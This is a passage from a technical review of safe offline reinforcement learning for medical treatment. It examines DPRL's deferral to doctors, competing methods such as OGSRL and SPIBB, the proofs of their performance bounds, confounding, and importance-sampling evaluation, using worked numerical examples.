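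The paper does not explain how rewards after a patient's last decision point enter the plan. The formulas and pseudocode of Sharma and colleagues use only stretches that end at another decision point, so taken literally they omit the final stretch, when a hospital patient recovers or dies. They would also fail on the running example, because each patient there has a single decision and R̃ would be zero divided by zero. The obvious fix is to treat the end of the record as another decision point with a value of zero, so that the final stretch counts too. The experiments' code presumably does something similar.

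Two smaller details matter when implementing the method from the paper. When a stretch ends at a decision point, the printed pseudocode includes the reward for the action taken there, then counts that reward again in the next stretch. It also uses only a patient's first visit to each decision point, so if a patient goes from F to G, back to F and then to H, the return to F becomes part of the stretch from G to H. Doctors chose the treatment on that second visit, but the new policy would choose it in future, so the model differs slightly from what would happen.

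### Avoiding unfamiliar states altogether

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, take almost the opposite view of rarely seen later states. They argue that restricting actions is not enough, because a series of treatments, each familiar for the patient's condition at the time, can still lead to conditions that the data do not cover, where the learner's predictions are unreliable. Their method, OGSRL, therefore tries to keep the whole course of treatment within the data.

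It begins with a classifier, the "guardian", which draws the tightest region that contains all but a small share of the recorded state-action pairs. The learner also builds a model of how patients respond to treatment and uses it to search for the policy with the highest return, subject to a limit on the expected discounted number of steps outside the region. Further limits restrict how long measurements such as blood oxygen and urine output stay at dangerous levels. Yan and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the policy stays inside the region for a chosen number of steps with high probability. The proof is for a classifier built from polynomials, but the experiments used a kernel-based approximation of it.

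They tested the method on records of 18,923 intensive-care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The policy set doses of fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Their main learner almost never agreed with the doctors until they added the guardian, which raised agreement to 55 percent. Estimated mortality with the guardian was 1.4 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for the doctors' own treatment. These are estimates from old records, and a fall of almost four-fifths from adjusting two treatments is large enough to cast doubt on the 1.4 percent figure. Adding the guardian to CQL had a smaller effect, raising agreement from 79 to 91 percent. Estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9 to 5.5 percent, but stayed below the doctors' figure.

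Much of the disagreement between OGSRL and DPRL is about who treats the patient in an unfamiliar state. OGSRL's policy must output a treatment in every state, so there is good reason to keep it away from states where its choice would be a guess. DPRL can defer to a doctor, and the data show how patients fared when doctors treated them in those states. Keeping to the data can also rule out good treatments. A classifier trained to find the tightest region will tend to exclude isolated cases first, and the good forest consists of such cases.

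But the objection partly applies to DPRL too. If the learner recommends the other treatment to everyone in A, three times as many patients will go on to the 100 later conditions. The estimate of 75 percent assumes that doctors will do as well with six patients in each condition as they did with two. That seems reasonable when the later care is routine, but less so when it depends on scarce specialists or operating theatres.

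A plan with several changes is also harder to check against the record than a plan with one change. If no recorded patient received fluids in F and then the newly recommended treatment in G, the learner estimates the value of the combination by joining parts of different patients' records. This estimate is valid only if the recorded state in G contains everything relevant about how the patient got there. OGSRL relies on the same assumption, because its guardian checks each state-action pair separately and cannot detect whether a sequence of familiar pairs has ever occurred.

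### When no two patients are the same

The method so far assumes a manageable number of patient states. When the state includes blood pressure, urine output and a dozen laboratory values, hardly any two patients share the same one, so nearly every count would be one. The continuous version, DPRL-C, instead uses patients in similar states.

For a new patient, the learner finds all recorded moments within a radius r of the patient's state. These neighbours replace the count. V̂ is their average return, and Q̂ for a treatment is the average return of the neighbours who received it. As before, a treatment is allowed only if at least N∧ neighbours received it and its Q̂ is at least V̂. If no treatment meets both conditions, the learner answers DEFER. Otherwise, it recommends the allowed treatment with the highest Q̂.

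The learner keeps the entire training record and computes an answer when each patient arrives, instead of storing a list of decision points. It uses a search tree to find neighbours quickly. Working directly from the record avoids assuming any particular mathematical relation between a patient's measurements and the outcome. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that keeping all the data can take a lot of storage and suggest compressing the record in future work.

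The radius determines which patients count as similar. If it is small, the learner compares the patient only with close matches, so few treatments reach the threshold and it mostly defers. A larger radius lets the learner recommend treatments more often, but it then averages over patients who may have needed different treatment. If the doctors gave vasopressors to the sicker patients within the radius, those who did not get the drug will have done better, and withholding it will look like an improvement even with a higher threshold.

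The learner's decisions also depend heavily on how it measures distance. Its basic measure is Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is meaningful only if the measurements are scaled appropriately. For the hospital data, Sharma and colleagues used weights from earlier work on the same condition. Lactate and mean blood pressure, for instance, have a weight of 15, compared with 3 for creatinine. They gave the treatment a weight of 10,000, so that in practice only patients with the same treatment could match.

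DPRL-C estimates each treatment's value assuming that doctors will make every later decision. Unlike the version for discrete states, it does not plan over multiple steps. Using its recommendations at every step amounts to one round of policy improvement. With exact estimates, this could not make the policy worse, but it can miss gains that depend on several changes together. Sharma and colleagues leave multi-step planning for continuous states to future work.

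A more serious gap is that the learner can count many neighbours from the same patient, while the proof of the guarantee uses at most one because a patient's successive measurements are not independent. Sharma and colleagues include all the neighbours in practice, which they say reduces the variance of the estimates. Their hospital training data contain 28,944 steps from 500 patients, or about 58 per patient, so a single patient whose condition and treatment hardly changed could in principle meet a threshold of 50 neighbours. Counting patients instead of steps would remove the problem, but the learner would defer more often.

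### Tests in simulation

The first large test used a 10-by-10 grid, in which the learner had to get from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each of the four moves worked as intended 90 percent of the time and was otherwise random. The recorded decisions came from a "careless expert" that moved optimally except in a few cells, where it took the worst move with probability 0.9. Sharma and colleagues drew 500 random datasets to test each method's reliability, and varied their size from 10 to 500 journeys.

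They measured safety by the 5 percent *conditional value at risk*, which is the average result over the worst 5 percent of datasets. By this measure, DPRL improved safely on the careless expert, and its average result over all datasets was about the same as those of SPIBB, PQI and CQL. DPRL also did better than SPIBB with estimated probabilities. SPIBB's worst results deteriorated when it used estimates instead of the expert's true probabilities. Simão and colleagues had found a similar weakness with short records.

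The careless expert suits DPRL well because his mistakes are large and confined to the same few cells, and there is nothing to improve elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues say the method does particularly well when the data contain systematic deviations of this kind and the learner does not have to act everywhere. An expert who was slightly wrong in every cell would be a harder case. Even with the careless expert, DPRL needs a lot of data. He avoids the worst move in a bad cell only one time in ten, so at a threshold of 20 the learner needs about 200 visits to that cell before a better move can qualify. Sharma and colleagues chose this threshold after trying six values in the simulator, which a hospital could not do.

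Sharma and colleagues tested the continuous version on the Atari games Qbert, Pong, Freeway, Bowling and Amidar. They first compressed the screen images into 16 numbers so that distances between states would be meaningful. Each learner trained on 100,000 recorded steps per game and then played 20 episodes. The researchers report that DPRL consistently learned good policies across the games.

The quality of the recorded play is not entirely clear. According to the main text, it came from an expert who took the worst action half the time. According to the appendix, half the actions came from a player fully trained for 10 million steps, and half from the same player after only 1 million. The earlier player would make far fewer terrible moves than one that deliberately chose the worst action, so the two descriptions imply quite different tests.

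The rival methods were also altered from their usual form. CQL used a small neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units on the compressed states. PQI used a rough count of neighbours in place of the density model in its original paper, and SPIBB had to estimate the recorded player's probabilities. Using the same compressed states for all the methods makes the comparison more even, but it doesn't show how the rivals would have done with the networks designed for them. DPRL's best threshold in all five games was 5, the lowest of the three that Sharma and colleagues tried. An average of five returns is weak support for a claim of high confidence, so the Atari results show that the method can perform well but provide little evidence about its safety.

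### Intensive-care patients with low blood pressure

The only test on real decisions used intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taken from the public MIMIC database. The main text refers to the third version of the database, but the appendix cites the paper on the fourth. Sharma and colleagues selected patients with at least seven readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg in their first 72 hours. Doctors usually treat such patients with fluids, vasopressors or both. Four dose levels for each treatment gave the learner 16 possible actions.

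Each patient's state had 29 features. Eleven were measurements such as blood pressure, lactate and urine output. The other 18 were ones medical experts had considered relevant, including treatments from the previous hours and whether anyone had ordered a particular laboratory test. A test order can be informative because doctors tend to test when they suspect a problem. The learner trained on 500 patients, with another 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

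The threshold was 50 and the radius 10. With about 58 decisions per patient, a deferral rate above 95 percent leaves fewer than three recommendations in a typical stay. A doctor could realistically consider each of them, whereas SPIBB, PQI and CQL make a recommendation at every step. DPRL was also the only one of the four methods with a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions.

That result is an off-policy estimate, based on patients whose doctors never saw the recommendations. The estimate combines a learned model of action values with corrections based on the recorded outcomes, and it requires the probability that doctors chose each treatment. DPRL learns without these probabilities, but Sharma and colleagues had to estimate them for the evaluation. They expected both these estimates and the estimated action values to be imperfect in parts of the state space.

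The gain is easier to examine in one respect, because any real difference from the doctors must come from fewer than 5 percent of the decisions, but Sharma and colleagues do not list those decisions. If most of them withheld a vasopressor from patients whose neighbours had done well without one, the apparent gain might only reflect that those neighbours were less ill. If most of them instead corrected a dose that doctors regularly got wrong, the gain would be much more credible.

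## Working out what the guarantee promises

DPRL also comes with a proof. For a finite list of states, Sharma and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ

ρ(new) − ρ(current) ≥ − (Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( log(C/δ) / N∧ )

where Vmax is the largest possible return, the smallest is zero, and C is the number of state-action pairs with at least N∧ records. The new policy may therefore lose something, and the right-hand side limits how much.

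### From one estimate to a whole policy

The proof starts with a single action in a single state. The learner allows the action only if its estimated advantage, Q̂ − V̂, is at least zero, so the action can do harm only if that estimate is too high. McDiarmid's inequality limits how often a quantity computed from independent results strays far from its expected value, provided that no single result can move it much. With N∧ patients on the action, one patient's result can move Q̂ by at most Vmax/N∧. The probability that the estimated advantage is too high by ε or more is then at most

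exp( −ε²N∧ / Vmax² )

The learner relies on up to C such estimates, and any of them could be wrong. The chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which statisticians call the *union bound*. Allowing each estimate a failure probability of δ/C keeps the total at δ, and solving for ε gives

ε = Vmax · √( log(C/δ) / N∧ )

So with probability 1 − δ, every allowed action has a true advantage of at least −ε.

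The last step turns a limit for one decision into a limit for a whole course of treatment. Suppose that the new policy makes only the first decision and doctors make the rest. By the definition of advantage, the expected return changes by the advantage of that one decision. If the new policy makes the second decision as well, the return changes by a further advantage, discounted by γ, and so on. The total is the *performance difference lemma*:

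ρ(new) − ρ(current) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where A is the advantage over the current policy and the patients follow the new policy. If every advantage is at least −ε, the sum is at least −ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or −ε/(1 − γ), which is the theorem.

The preprint's appendix ends with 2N∧ where the theorem has N∧, which would make the permitted loss 29 percent smaller, but the appendix's own steps give N∧. The larger loss permitted by N∧ accounts for the error added to V̂ by rewards that patients collect between arriving in a state and first receiving the action there. When each patient has only one decision, there are no such rewards, and 2N∧ would be correct. Two inequalities in the middle of the proof are also reversed.

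The argument works for any policy that keeps to the list of allowed actions, so a learner that picked from the list at random would have the same guarantee as one that planned carefully.

### A cap on losses

With returns between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, 100 well-recorded pairs, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 50, ε is 0.39, and dividing by 1 − γ gives a permitted loss of 3.9. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is uninformative. The permitted loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the threshold, so reducing it to 0.1 takes about 76,000 records of each pair.

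Even with that many records, the theorem would not show that the new policy is better. Its right-hand side is never positive because the proof uses only the sign of each estimated advantage. An action that looks 30 points better than the doctors' choices gets the same guarantee as one that looks just as good as theirs.

In the four groups of patients, γ is 0 and six pairs have at least 50 records, so ε is 0.31. DPRL changes treatment in groups A and C, where 693 of 1,203 patients recovered under the doctors' care. Under the guarantee, the new policy could result in up to 372 fewer recoveries, while its estimated gain is 63.

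A similar calculation can certify a gain if it keeps the size of each estimated advantage and the actual number of patients. With one decision per patient, when n of the m patients in a state received a treatment, McDiarmid's inequality allows for an error of √( ½ · log(8/δ) · (1/n − 1/m) ), where 8 is the number of pairs in the whole table. For the other treatment this gives:

| State | Estimated advantage | Allowance for error | Advantage is at least |
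|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10.0 points | 9.2 | +0.8 |
| B | +9.5 points | 34.7 | −25.2 |
| C | +0.5 points | 6.5 | −6.0 |
| D | +59.1 points | 91.3 | −32.2 |

Only the change in A is certified as an improvement over the mix of treatments that doctors gave. A learner that required a positive lower limit would recommend the change in A and defer in the other three states, including C.

### Comparison with SPIBB's bound

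For 100 states and 4 actions, SPIBB's formula permits a much larger loss. The table uses γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and returns between 0 and 1, with SPIBB's estimated improvement set to zero.

| Bound | Permitted loss at 50 records | Records per pair for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPRL, 100 well-recorded pairs | 3.9 | 76,000 |
| DPRL, all 400 pairs well recorded | 4.2 | 90,000 |
| SPIBB | 71 | 25 million |
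| SPIBB, tighter proof | 33 | 5.5 million |

SPIBB needs about 330 times as many records as DPRL with 100 pairs. A factor of 32 comes from the constants in the two formulas. Laroche and colleagues suspect that their proof doubles the error unnecessarily, which would make the required number of records four times too high, but they have not proved this. The remaining factor of about 10 arises because SPIBB's proof needs an accurate probability for every possible set of next states (2¹⁰⁰ sets for 100 states), while DPRL needs only the average return that follows each action.

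In the abstract of the published version, Sharma and colleagues emphasize that the guarantee depends on the number of frequently observed pairs instead of the size of the state space. Reducing the number of pairs makes only a small difference, because it enters the bound through a logarithm. Quadrupling the number raises the permitted loss only from 3.9 to 4.2. In their comparison on 50 simulated records of the "forest" problem, DPRL had the tightest bound at thresholds of 1, 10 and 100. But with γ = 0.9, the permitted loss is still 1.7 even for a single pair with 100 records.

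The last row of the table comes from *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023), which tightens SPIBB's bound without changing the algorithm. The proof replaces each move to one of many next states with a series of yes-or-no questions: did the patient go to the first state, if not, to the second, and so on. Each question has only two answers, so the number of possible sets no longer matters. The series adds quantities to estimate, but their number also enters the bound through a logarithm. With four actions, the new bound is tighter than the original when there are at least seven states. A second version, which calculates the error of each yes-or-no estimate more exactly, is tighter still. For 100 states with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, limiting the loss to 0.1 still requires more than 10 million records per pair, which the paper describes as infeasible in practice.

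Wienhöft and colleagues also tested how the tighter bounds affect the learned policies. They set SPIBB's threshold by hand, calculated the margin it implied, and found the lower threshold that gives the same margin under each new bound. On the 25-cell grid, the learner with the lowest threshold needed about half as much data as standard SPIBB to start outperforming the current policy. However, the margins at practical thresholds are far too large to guarantee anything, so matching them does not show that the two learners are equally safe.

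SPIBB's bound has one advantage over DPRL's. It subtracts the improvement estimated in the learner's model from the permitted loss, so with enough data it can prove a gain.

### Counting only the time spent at decision points

The theorem's bound allows for a possible loss from the new policy at every step, although DPRL defers at most of them. In a deferred state the doctors choose the action, and the average advantage of their choices over their own policy is zero. Sharma and colleagues use this to leave deferred states out of the union bound, but the last step of their proof still assumes the worst case for every decision.

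Their proof supports a stronger result, which they do not state. In the performance difference lemma, all the terms from deferred states are zero on average. Let d be the share of discounted time that patients spend at decision points under the new policy, with step t carrying a weight of (1 − γ)γᵗ. Then

ρ(new) − ρ(current) ≥ − (d / (1 − γ)) · Vmax · √( log(C/δ) / N∧ )

If d is 5 percent, the permitted loss in the example drops from 3.9 to about 0.2. Limiting the loss to 0.1 then requires about 190 records per pair instead of 76,000. Deferring more often therefore strengthens the guarantee even if the threshold stays the same.

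DPRL deferred more than 95 percent of the time in the intensive-care experiment, but that doesn't make d 5 percent, because the figure describes patients whom doctors treated without the learner's advice. The new policy changes which states patients reach. If withholding a drug keeps a patient's blood pressure low for longer, that patient may return to the same decision point repeatedly. The record shows only how much time patients spent at decision points under the current policy, so d has to be estimated, and any confidence statement has to include the error in that estimate.

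The permitted loss also depends on when the changes occur, because early decisions carry more weight. For a patient with 58 decisions, three changes are about 5 percent of the total. With γ = 0.9, the permitted loss is 1.06 if the changes are to the first three decisions and 0.003 if they are to the last three.

A hospital could avoid estimating d by limiting the number of changes per patient. The discounted weights of m changes add up to at most m, so the loss is at most m times ε. With one change per patient, the permitted loss at a threshold of 50 is 0.39, and lowering it to 0.1 requires 760 records per pair. However, the learner must then defer after its first recommendation, even when a later one would have been more useful.

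### Gaps in the proof

As in the continuous version, the algorithm counts visits, but the proof requires each visit to come from a different patient. If ten patients each received an action five times in the same state, they would meet a threshold of 50 but supply only ten returns. With ten returns per pair, the permitted loss in the example rises from 3.9 to 8.7.

A subtler problem is that the union bound adds up failure probabilities over a list of actions, and this list comes from the same data as the estimates. This does no harm when there is one decision per patient, because the counts that determine the list depend only on who arrived and what the doctors chose, both of which come before the outcomes. With several decisions per patient, the counts also depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose a treatment in F sends patients to G when it works. If the treatment happened to work unusually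 often in the data, more patients reach G, and more actions there pass the count threshold. The length of the list then depends on the same luck that inflates the estimate in F, and the proof does not account for this dependence.

The proof also splits a patient's return into the part before an action and the part after it, and treats the two as independent. This is reasonable if the state contains everything that affects what happens next. If the state omits how frail a patient is, for example, frailty will affect both parts and make them dependent.

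A cruder argument avoids these two difficulties. It bounds the errors in Q̂ and V̂ separately, rather than the error in their difference, for all 400 pairs and all 100 states, including those with few records. Each error is at most Vmax · √( log(500/δ) / 2N∧ ), so the error in the advantage is at most twice that. The list of pairs and states is now fixed in advance, and the argument requires only that the returns of different patients be independent. The permitted loss at 50 patients per pair rises from 3.9 to 6.1, and a loss of 0.1 requires about 184,000 patients per pair. Avoiding the two difficulties therefore makes the numbers worse by a modest factor. The cruder bound also holds for every threshold at once, so a hospital could choose the threshold after looking at the data.

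Scholl and colleagues handled both points similarly in their corrected proof for the soft version of SPIBB, taking the union over all pairs and stating the independence of returns as a condition. They also noticed that such proofs need a limit on individual returns, whereas Vmax often denotes a limit on expected returns. If the reward is the number of days a patient spends at home, the average might never exceed 20 while one patient reaches 90. Using 20 in the formula would understate the permitted loss by a factor of 4.5.

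Another of their refinements uses the variance of the returns as well as the number of returns. When nearly all patients have the same outcome, an accurate estimate needs fewer records. With few records, however, this version is looser than the ordinary one, and it did not significantly improve the policies in their experiments.

### The bound for continuous states

When the learner averages over similar patients, their differences add another source of error. The theorem for DPRL-C reads

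ρ(new) − ρ(current) ≥ − (Vmax / (1 − γ)) · √( log(M/δ) / 2N∧ ) − 3εr

Here M, which replaces C, is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the well-recorded part of the data. The new term, εr, is the most that an action's value can differ between two patients within r of each other. It enters the proof three times, once for using neighbours' returns and twice for moving between a patient's state and the nearest ball in the cover.

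The printed formula seems too favourable in two places. It again has 2N∧, although the proof refers back to the discrete case. It also adds 3εr only once for the whole course of treatment, although the error can occur at every decision. By the performance difference lemma, this term would be 3εr/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and εr = 0.02, that is 0.6 instead of 0.06.

Adding more records does not reduce this term unless the radius also shrinks. Sharma and colleagues suggest estimating M with a clustering algorithm, but they give no way to estimate εr, which depends on the true action values.

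Doctors' choices can also vary within the radius, and εr does not measure this. Suppose doctors give a small group of patients a special treatment that cures 90 percent, while their neighbours get treatments that cure 60 percent on average. If the special treatment has too few records, the learner may recommend a third treatment that cures 70 percent. That is better than the neighbourhood average but lowers the small group's cure rate by 20 percentage points, even if each treatment has the same cure rate for everyone within the radius.

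### Problems that more records cannot fix

All these bounds describe errors from having too few patients. They assume that the record would give the right answer if it were large enough. *Confounding*, in which an unrecorded factor influences both the doctors' choice and the outcome, breaks this assumption.

In A, for example, doctors may have mostly kept the other treatment for sturdy patients without recording who was frail:

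| Patients in A | Usual treatment | Other treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 170/200 (85%) | 144/180 (80%) |
| Frail | 70/200 (35%) | 6/20 (30%) |
| All | 240/400 (60%) | 150/200 (75%) |

The bottom row is the original record, in which the other treatment looks 15 points better, but within each group it is 5 points worse. At the within-group rates, giving it to all 600 patients would produce 370 recoveries, 20 fewer than under the doctors, whereas the learner predicted 60 more.

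The certificate for A would then be false, because it puts the advantage of the other treatment at +0.8 points or more when the true figure is −3.3. Collecting more data would make this worse. With ten times as many patients in the same proportions, the lower limit would rise to +7.1 points. Deferring in poorly recorded states would not help either, because A is one of the best-recorded states in the table.

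A patient's history can supply some of the missing information. In *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, Simão, Suilen and Jansen study safe policy improvement when the learner sees only part of the state. A finite-state controller is a policy with a limited memory, so it can respond to earlier observations as well as the latest one. Memory could help to identify frail patients if they had reacted badly to an earlier drug, but not if their frailty left no trace in the record before the decision.

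A changed population can make a sound estimate wrong. Suppose that doctors in A had assigned treatments at random, and that the other treatment raises recovery by 25 points in younger patients and lowers it by 5 in older ones. If two thirds of the patients are young, the average benefit is 15 points. In a hospital where one patient in ten is young, the same treatment lowers recovery by an average of 2 points. Adding age to the state would solve this problem but leave fewer records per state.

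The current policy can change as well. If doctors in A have since learned to give the other treatment to 90 percent of patients, their recovery rate is now 73.5 percent, and switching everyone gains 1.5 points instead of 10. Care in the deferred states can also change, and DPRL's estimates depend on that care. Wienhöft and colleagues mention a safe improvement method from 2020 for environments that change over time, but the bounds above all assume a fixed environment.

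Finally, the guarantee concerns only the reward the designers chose. Suppose "recovery" in A means leaving hospital alive, and 25 percent of those discharged after the other treatment die within a month, compared with 5 percent after the usual one. Survival at one month is then 56 percent with the other treatment and 57 percent with the usual one, although the recorded reward is still 15 points higher for the other treatment.

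A margin measured in reward is also hard to convert into deaths. Yan and colleagues report that their guarded learner increased reward by 51 percent over the doctors and reduced estimated mortality by almost four-fifths, but their theorems do not certify the reduction in mortality.

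## Testing the changed policy before accepting it

The guarantees in the previous section cover any policy a learner might produce, which is partly why they are so loose. A hospital that already has a proposed policy can test that one policy on patient records the learner did not use. But doctors chose the treatments in those records, often differently from how the new policy would have.

### Reweighting the recorded patients

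*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each patient's weight is a product over all their decisions:

w = [ π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁) ] · [ π(a₂|s₂) / π_b(a₂|s₂) ] · …

where π is the new policy and π_b the current one. If doctors give a treatment to one patient in three and the new policy gives it to everyone, each patient who received it counts as three. A patient who received something that the new policy never gives counts as zero. *Weighted importance sampling*, which *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025) applies to intensive-care records, then estimates the new policy's value as

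V̂ = Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Rᵢ is patient i's discounted return. The ordinary version divides by the number of patients instead. Dividing by the weights keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns but introduces a bias. With one record, for instance, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's own return, whichever policy is under test. The bias disappears as records accumulate, and *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prefers the weighted version because it can be more stable.

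The *effective sample size* measures how many patients the estimate really rests on:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) describes the effective sample size as the number of full-information examples that the recorded data can supply for the policy in question. It equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal and is close to 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight.

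Most learned policies choose a single treatment in each state. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) points out that, for such policies, only patients whose every treatment matches the new policy have nonzero weight. Very few patients match throughout a long course of treatment.

### Why deferral leaves more usable records

In a deferred state the new policy is the current policy, so the ratio π/π_b is 1 and the step drops out of the product. Only the changes reduce the number of usable records. For example, suppose that each of 1,000 patients has ten decisions, and that doctors choose what the new policy would recommend half the time, independently at each decision:

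| Decisions the new policy changes | Share of patients who match | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 250 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 125 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | about 1 |

With ten changes, there is a 38 percent chance that no patient in the record matches the new policy. If exactly one patient matches and that patient recovered, weighted importance sampling estimates the new policy's recovery rate at 100 percent, and ordinary importance sampling estimates it at 102 percent.

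Effective sample size also collapses in hospital data. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, report it for 500 held-out patients. The clinicians' own behaviour, which a policy that always defers would reproduce, has an effective sample size of 500. The paper's language-model policy has 1.9, even with a cap on the ratio at each step that affected 47 percent of the ratios. Lee et al. do not treat this as a judgment on their own estimates, which also use a fitted model of the policy's value. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluates treatments for stroke and finds an effective sample size of 94 among 44,894 patients, or 0.2 percent. It cites 10 percent as a common minimum. The largest weight was close to a quadrillion.

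Another advantage of deferral is that the evaluator needs to know how often doctors choose each treatment only in states where the policy makes a change. In a deferred state, the ratio is exactly 1 whatever those probabilities are. If every estimated ratio were 5 percent too high, the weight of a patient with 58 decisions would be 17 times its correct value under a policy that never defers, but only 16 percent too high under one that defers on all but three of them.

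Researchers often try to make a policy that never defers easier to evaluate by *softening* it. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual method, which gives the recommended action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others. With ε = 0.1, this raises the effective sample size for ten changed decisions from about 1 to 7. But the estimate is then for a policy that departs from the recommended action a tenth of the time, and no hospital intends to use such a policy. Deferring in nine of the ten decisions gives an effective sample size of 500, and the policy evaluated is the one patients would get.

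A large effective sample size can be misleading when a policy defers. In the running table, a policy that changes treatment only in D has an effective sample size of 212, because the 1,600 patients in A, B and C all have a weight of 1. But only the three patients in D who received the other treatment provide evidence about the change. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the effective sample size separately for the patients whose treatment the policy would change.

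### One test for the whole policy

High Confidence Policy Improvement, the method that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015, turns such estimates into a decision. The user supplies a minimum performance ρ₋ and an acceptable error probability δ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It puts a fifth of the recorded trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It searches for one candidate policy using the training set alone. It favours candidates that seem likely to pass the later test, and chooses the one with the highest estimated performance among them.
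3. It calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

The learner splits the data because searching and testing on the same data inflates the error rate. If it tests two bad policies and each has a probability δ of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 2δ. A search through thousands of policies would make the test almost worthless. With a separate test set, the learner tests only one policy, which it chose without using the test data.

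Thomas and colleagues calculate the lower bound in three ways. A concentration inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the data but gives a very cautious bound. In their simulation with a skewed distribution, it made no errors in 100,000 trials, although the setting allowed an error rate of 5 percent. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted returns is roughly normal, which requires many records when a few weights are huge. A bootstrap, which recalculates the average on 2,000 random resamples of the data, had an error rate close to 5 percent at all the sample sizes they tried. The last two methods give tighter bounds, but their error rates can exceed δ.

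With few records, the search tends to find a candidate that looks excellent on the training set and then fails. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues can restrict the search to mixtures of the current policy and a new one:

μ(a|s) = α · π(a|s) + (1 − α) · π₀(a|s)

where π₀ is the current policy, and cross-validation on the training set chooses α. If the current policy takes an action 40 percent of the time and α is 0.5, the mixture can take it between 20 and 70 percent of the time. This amounts to deferring a little at every decision. In the ten-decision example the effective sample size becomes n/(1 + α²)¹⁰, which for 1,000 patients is 107 when α = 0.5 and 676 when α = 0.2. The mixture keeps the data usable, but a hospital would have to follow it by drawing lots at every decision, as with SPIBB's copied probabilities.

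In the standard Mountain Car simulation, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the version with the concentration inequality needed 900 trajectories to find a safe improvement. Restricting the search to mixtures reduced this to 400. When the algorithm ran repeatedly, with each accepted policy collecting the next data, the bootstrap version needed as few as 50. The algorithm accepted bad policies in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases in Mountain Car, and never in a small grid or in a simulation built on a company's advertising data.

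The running table shows how a single test can reject a policy whose estimated recovery rate is higher than the doctors'. Suppose the test set contains four fifths of the patients, in the same proportions as the table, and ρ₋ is the doctors' recovery rate of 58.7 percent. For a policy that gives everyone the other treatment, the estimate is 70.9 percent, but the t-test's lower bound is 56.1 percent. The policy fails, mainly because each of the three lucky patients in D has a weight of 68. A policy that changes treatment only in A has an estimate of 62.0 percent and a lower bound of 58.3 percent, so it fails too, even though the evidence in A is good.

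### A test in each state

The alternative is to test each change separately. A one-sided 95 percent test asks whether the lower bound on the difference in recovery rates, other treatment minus usual, is above zero. The table gives the differences in percentage points:

| State | Observed difference | Lower bound, one test at 5% | Lower bound, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +15 | +8.6 | +6.2 |
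| B | +10 | −5.2 | −10.7 |
| C | +1 | −5.7 | −8.1 |
| D | +60 | fails (p = 0.067) | fails |

Only A passes, as it did with the more cautious bound in the previous section.

D needs a different calculation because the standard formula estimates the uncertainty of a recovery rate from its observed variation, and three recoveries out of three show none. The formula would put D's lower bound at +54 points, so the least supported change in the table would pass by the widest margin. An exact test avoids this error. If the two treatments were equally good, there would be a 6.7 percent chance that all three patients on the other treatment were among the 83 who recovered. That is above the 5 percent limit, so D fails, though narrowly. Four recoveries out of four would have had a 2.8 percent chance and passed.

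Running four tests at 5 percent each can raise the chance of at least one false approval to as much as 20 percent. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error probability by the number of tests, so each must pass at 1.25 percent. A still passes, but four recoveries in D would not have been enough. The corrected bound for A corresponds to 25 extra recoveries among the 400 patients who would switch. Measured as an advantage over the doctors' mix of treatments, the bound is 4.1 points, compared with 0.8 in the previous section, where the bound did not assume that averages are roughly normal.

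The correction lowers each bound more as the number of states grows. If A were one of 1,000 states, its lower bound would be −0.3 points and the learner would have to defer in every state in the table. A hospital can reduce this effect by using separate data to choose a few promising changes and then testing only those.

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, test each policy change during learning. Their Bayesian method, ESRL, starts with a prior distribution over models of the environment, updates it with the recorded data and draws a few hundred models from the posterior. It then works backwards from the last time step. In each state, it uses half of the models to choose the best action by vote and the other half to estimate the probability that this action is no better than the one doctors usually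 take. If that probability is below a chosen level α, the policy switches to the new action. Otherwise it keeps the doctors' action. Because ESRL has already chosen the actions for later steps, each comparison accounts for the policy changes at those steps.

The two halves contain different draws of models, but all the draws are based on the same patients, so this split, unlike that of Thomas and colleagues, does not protect against a lucky record. That protection has to come from the prior. In D, for example, a uniform prior, which treats every recovery rate as equally likely beforehand, gives a 2.7 percent probability that the other treatment is no better than the usual one. A learner with α = 0.05 would therefore approve the change based on three patients. With a prior worth ten patients and centred on 40 percent, the probability is about one in six, and the learner would keep the usual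 treatment. In A, the learner would approve the change under either prior.

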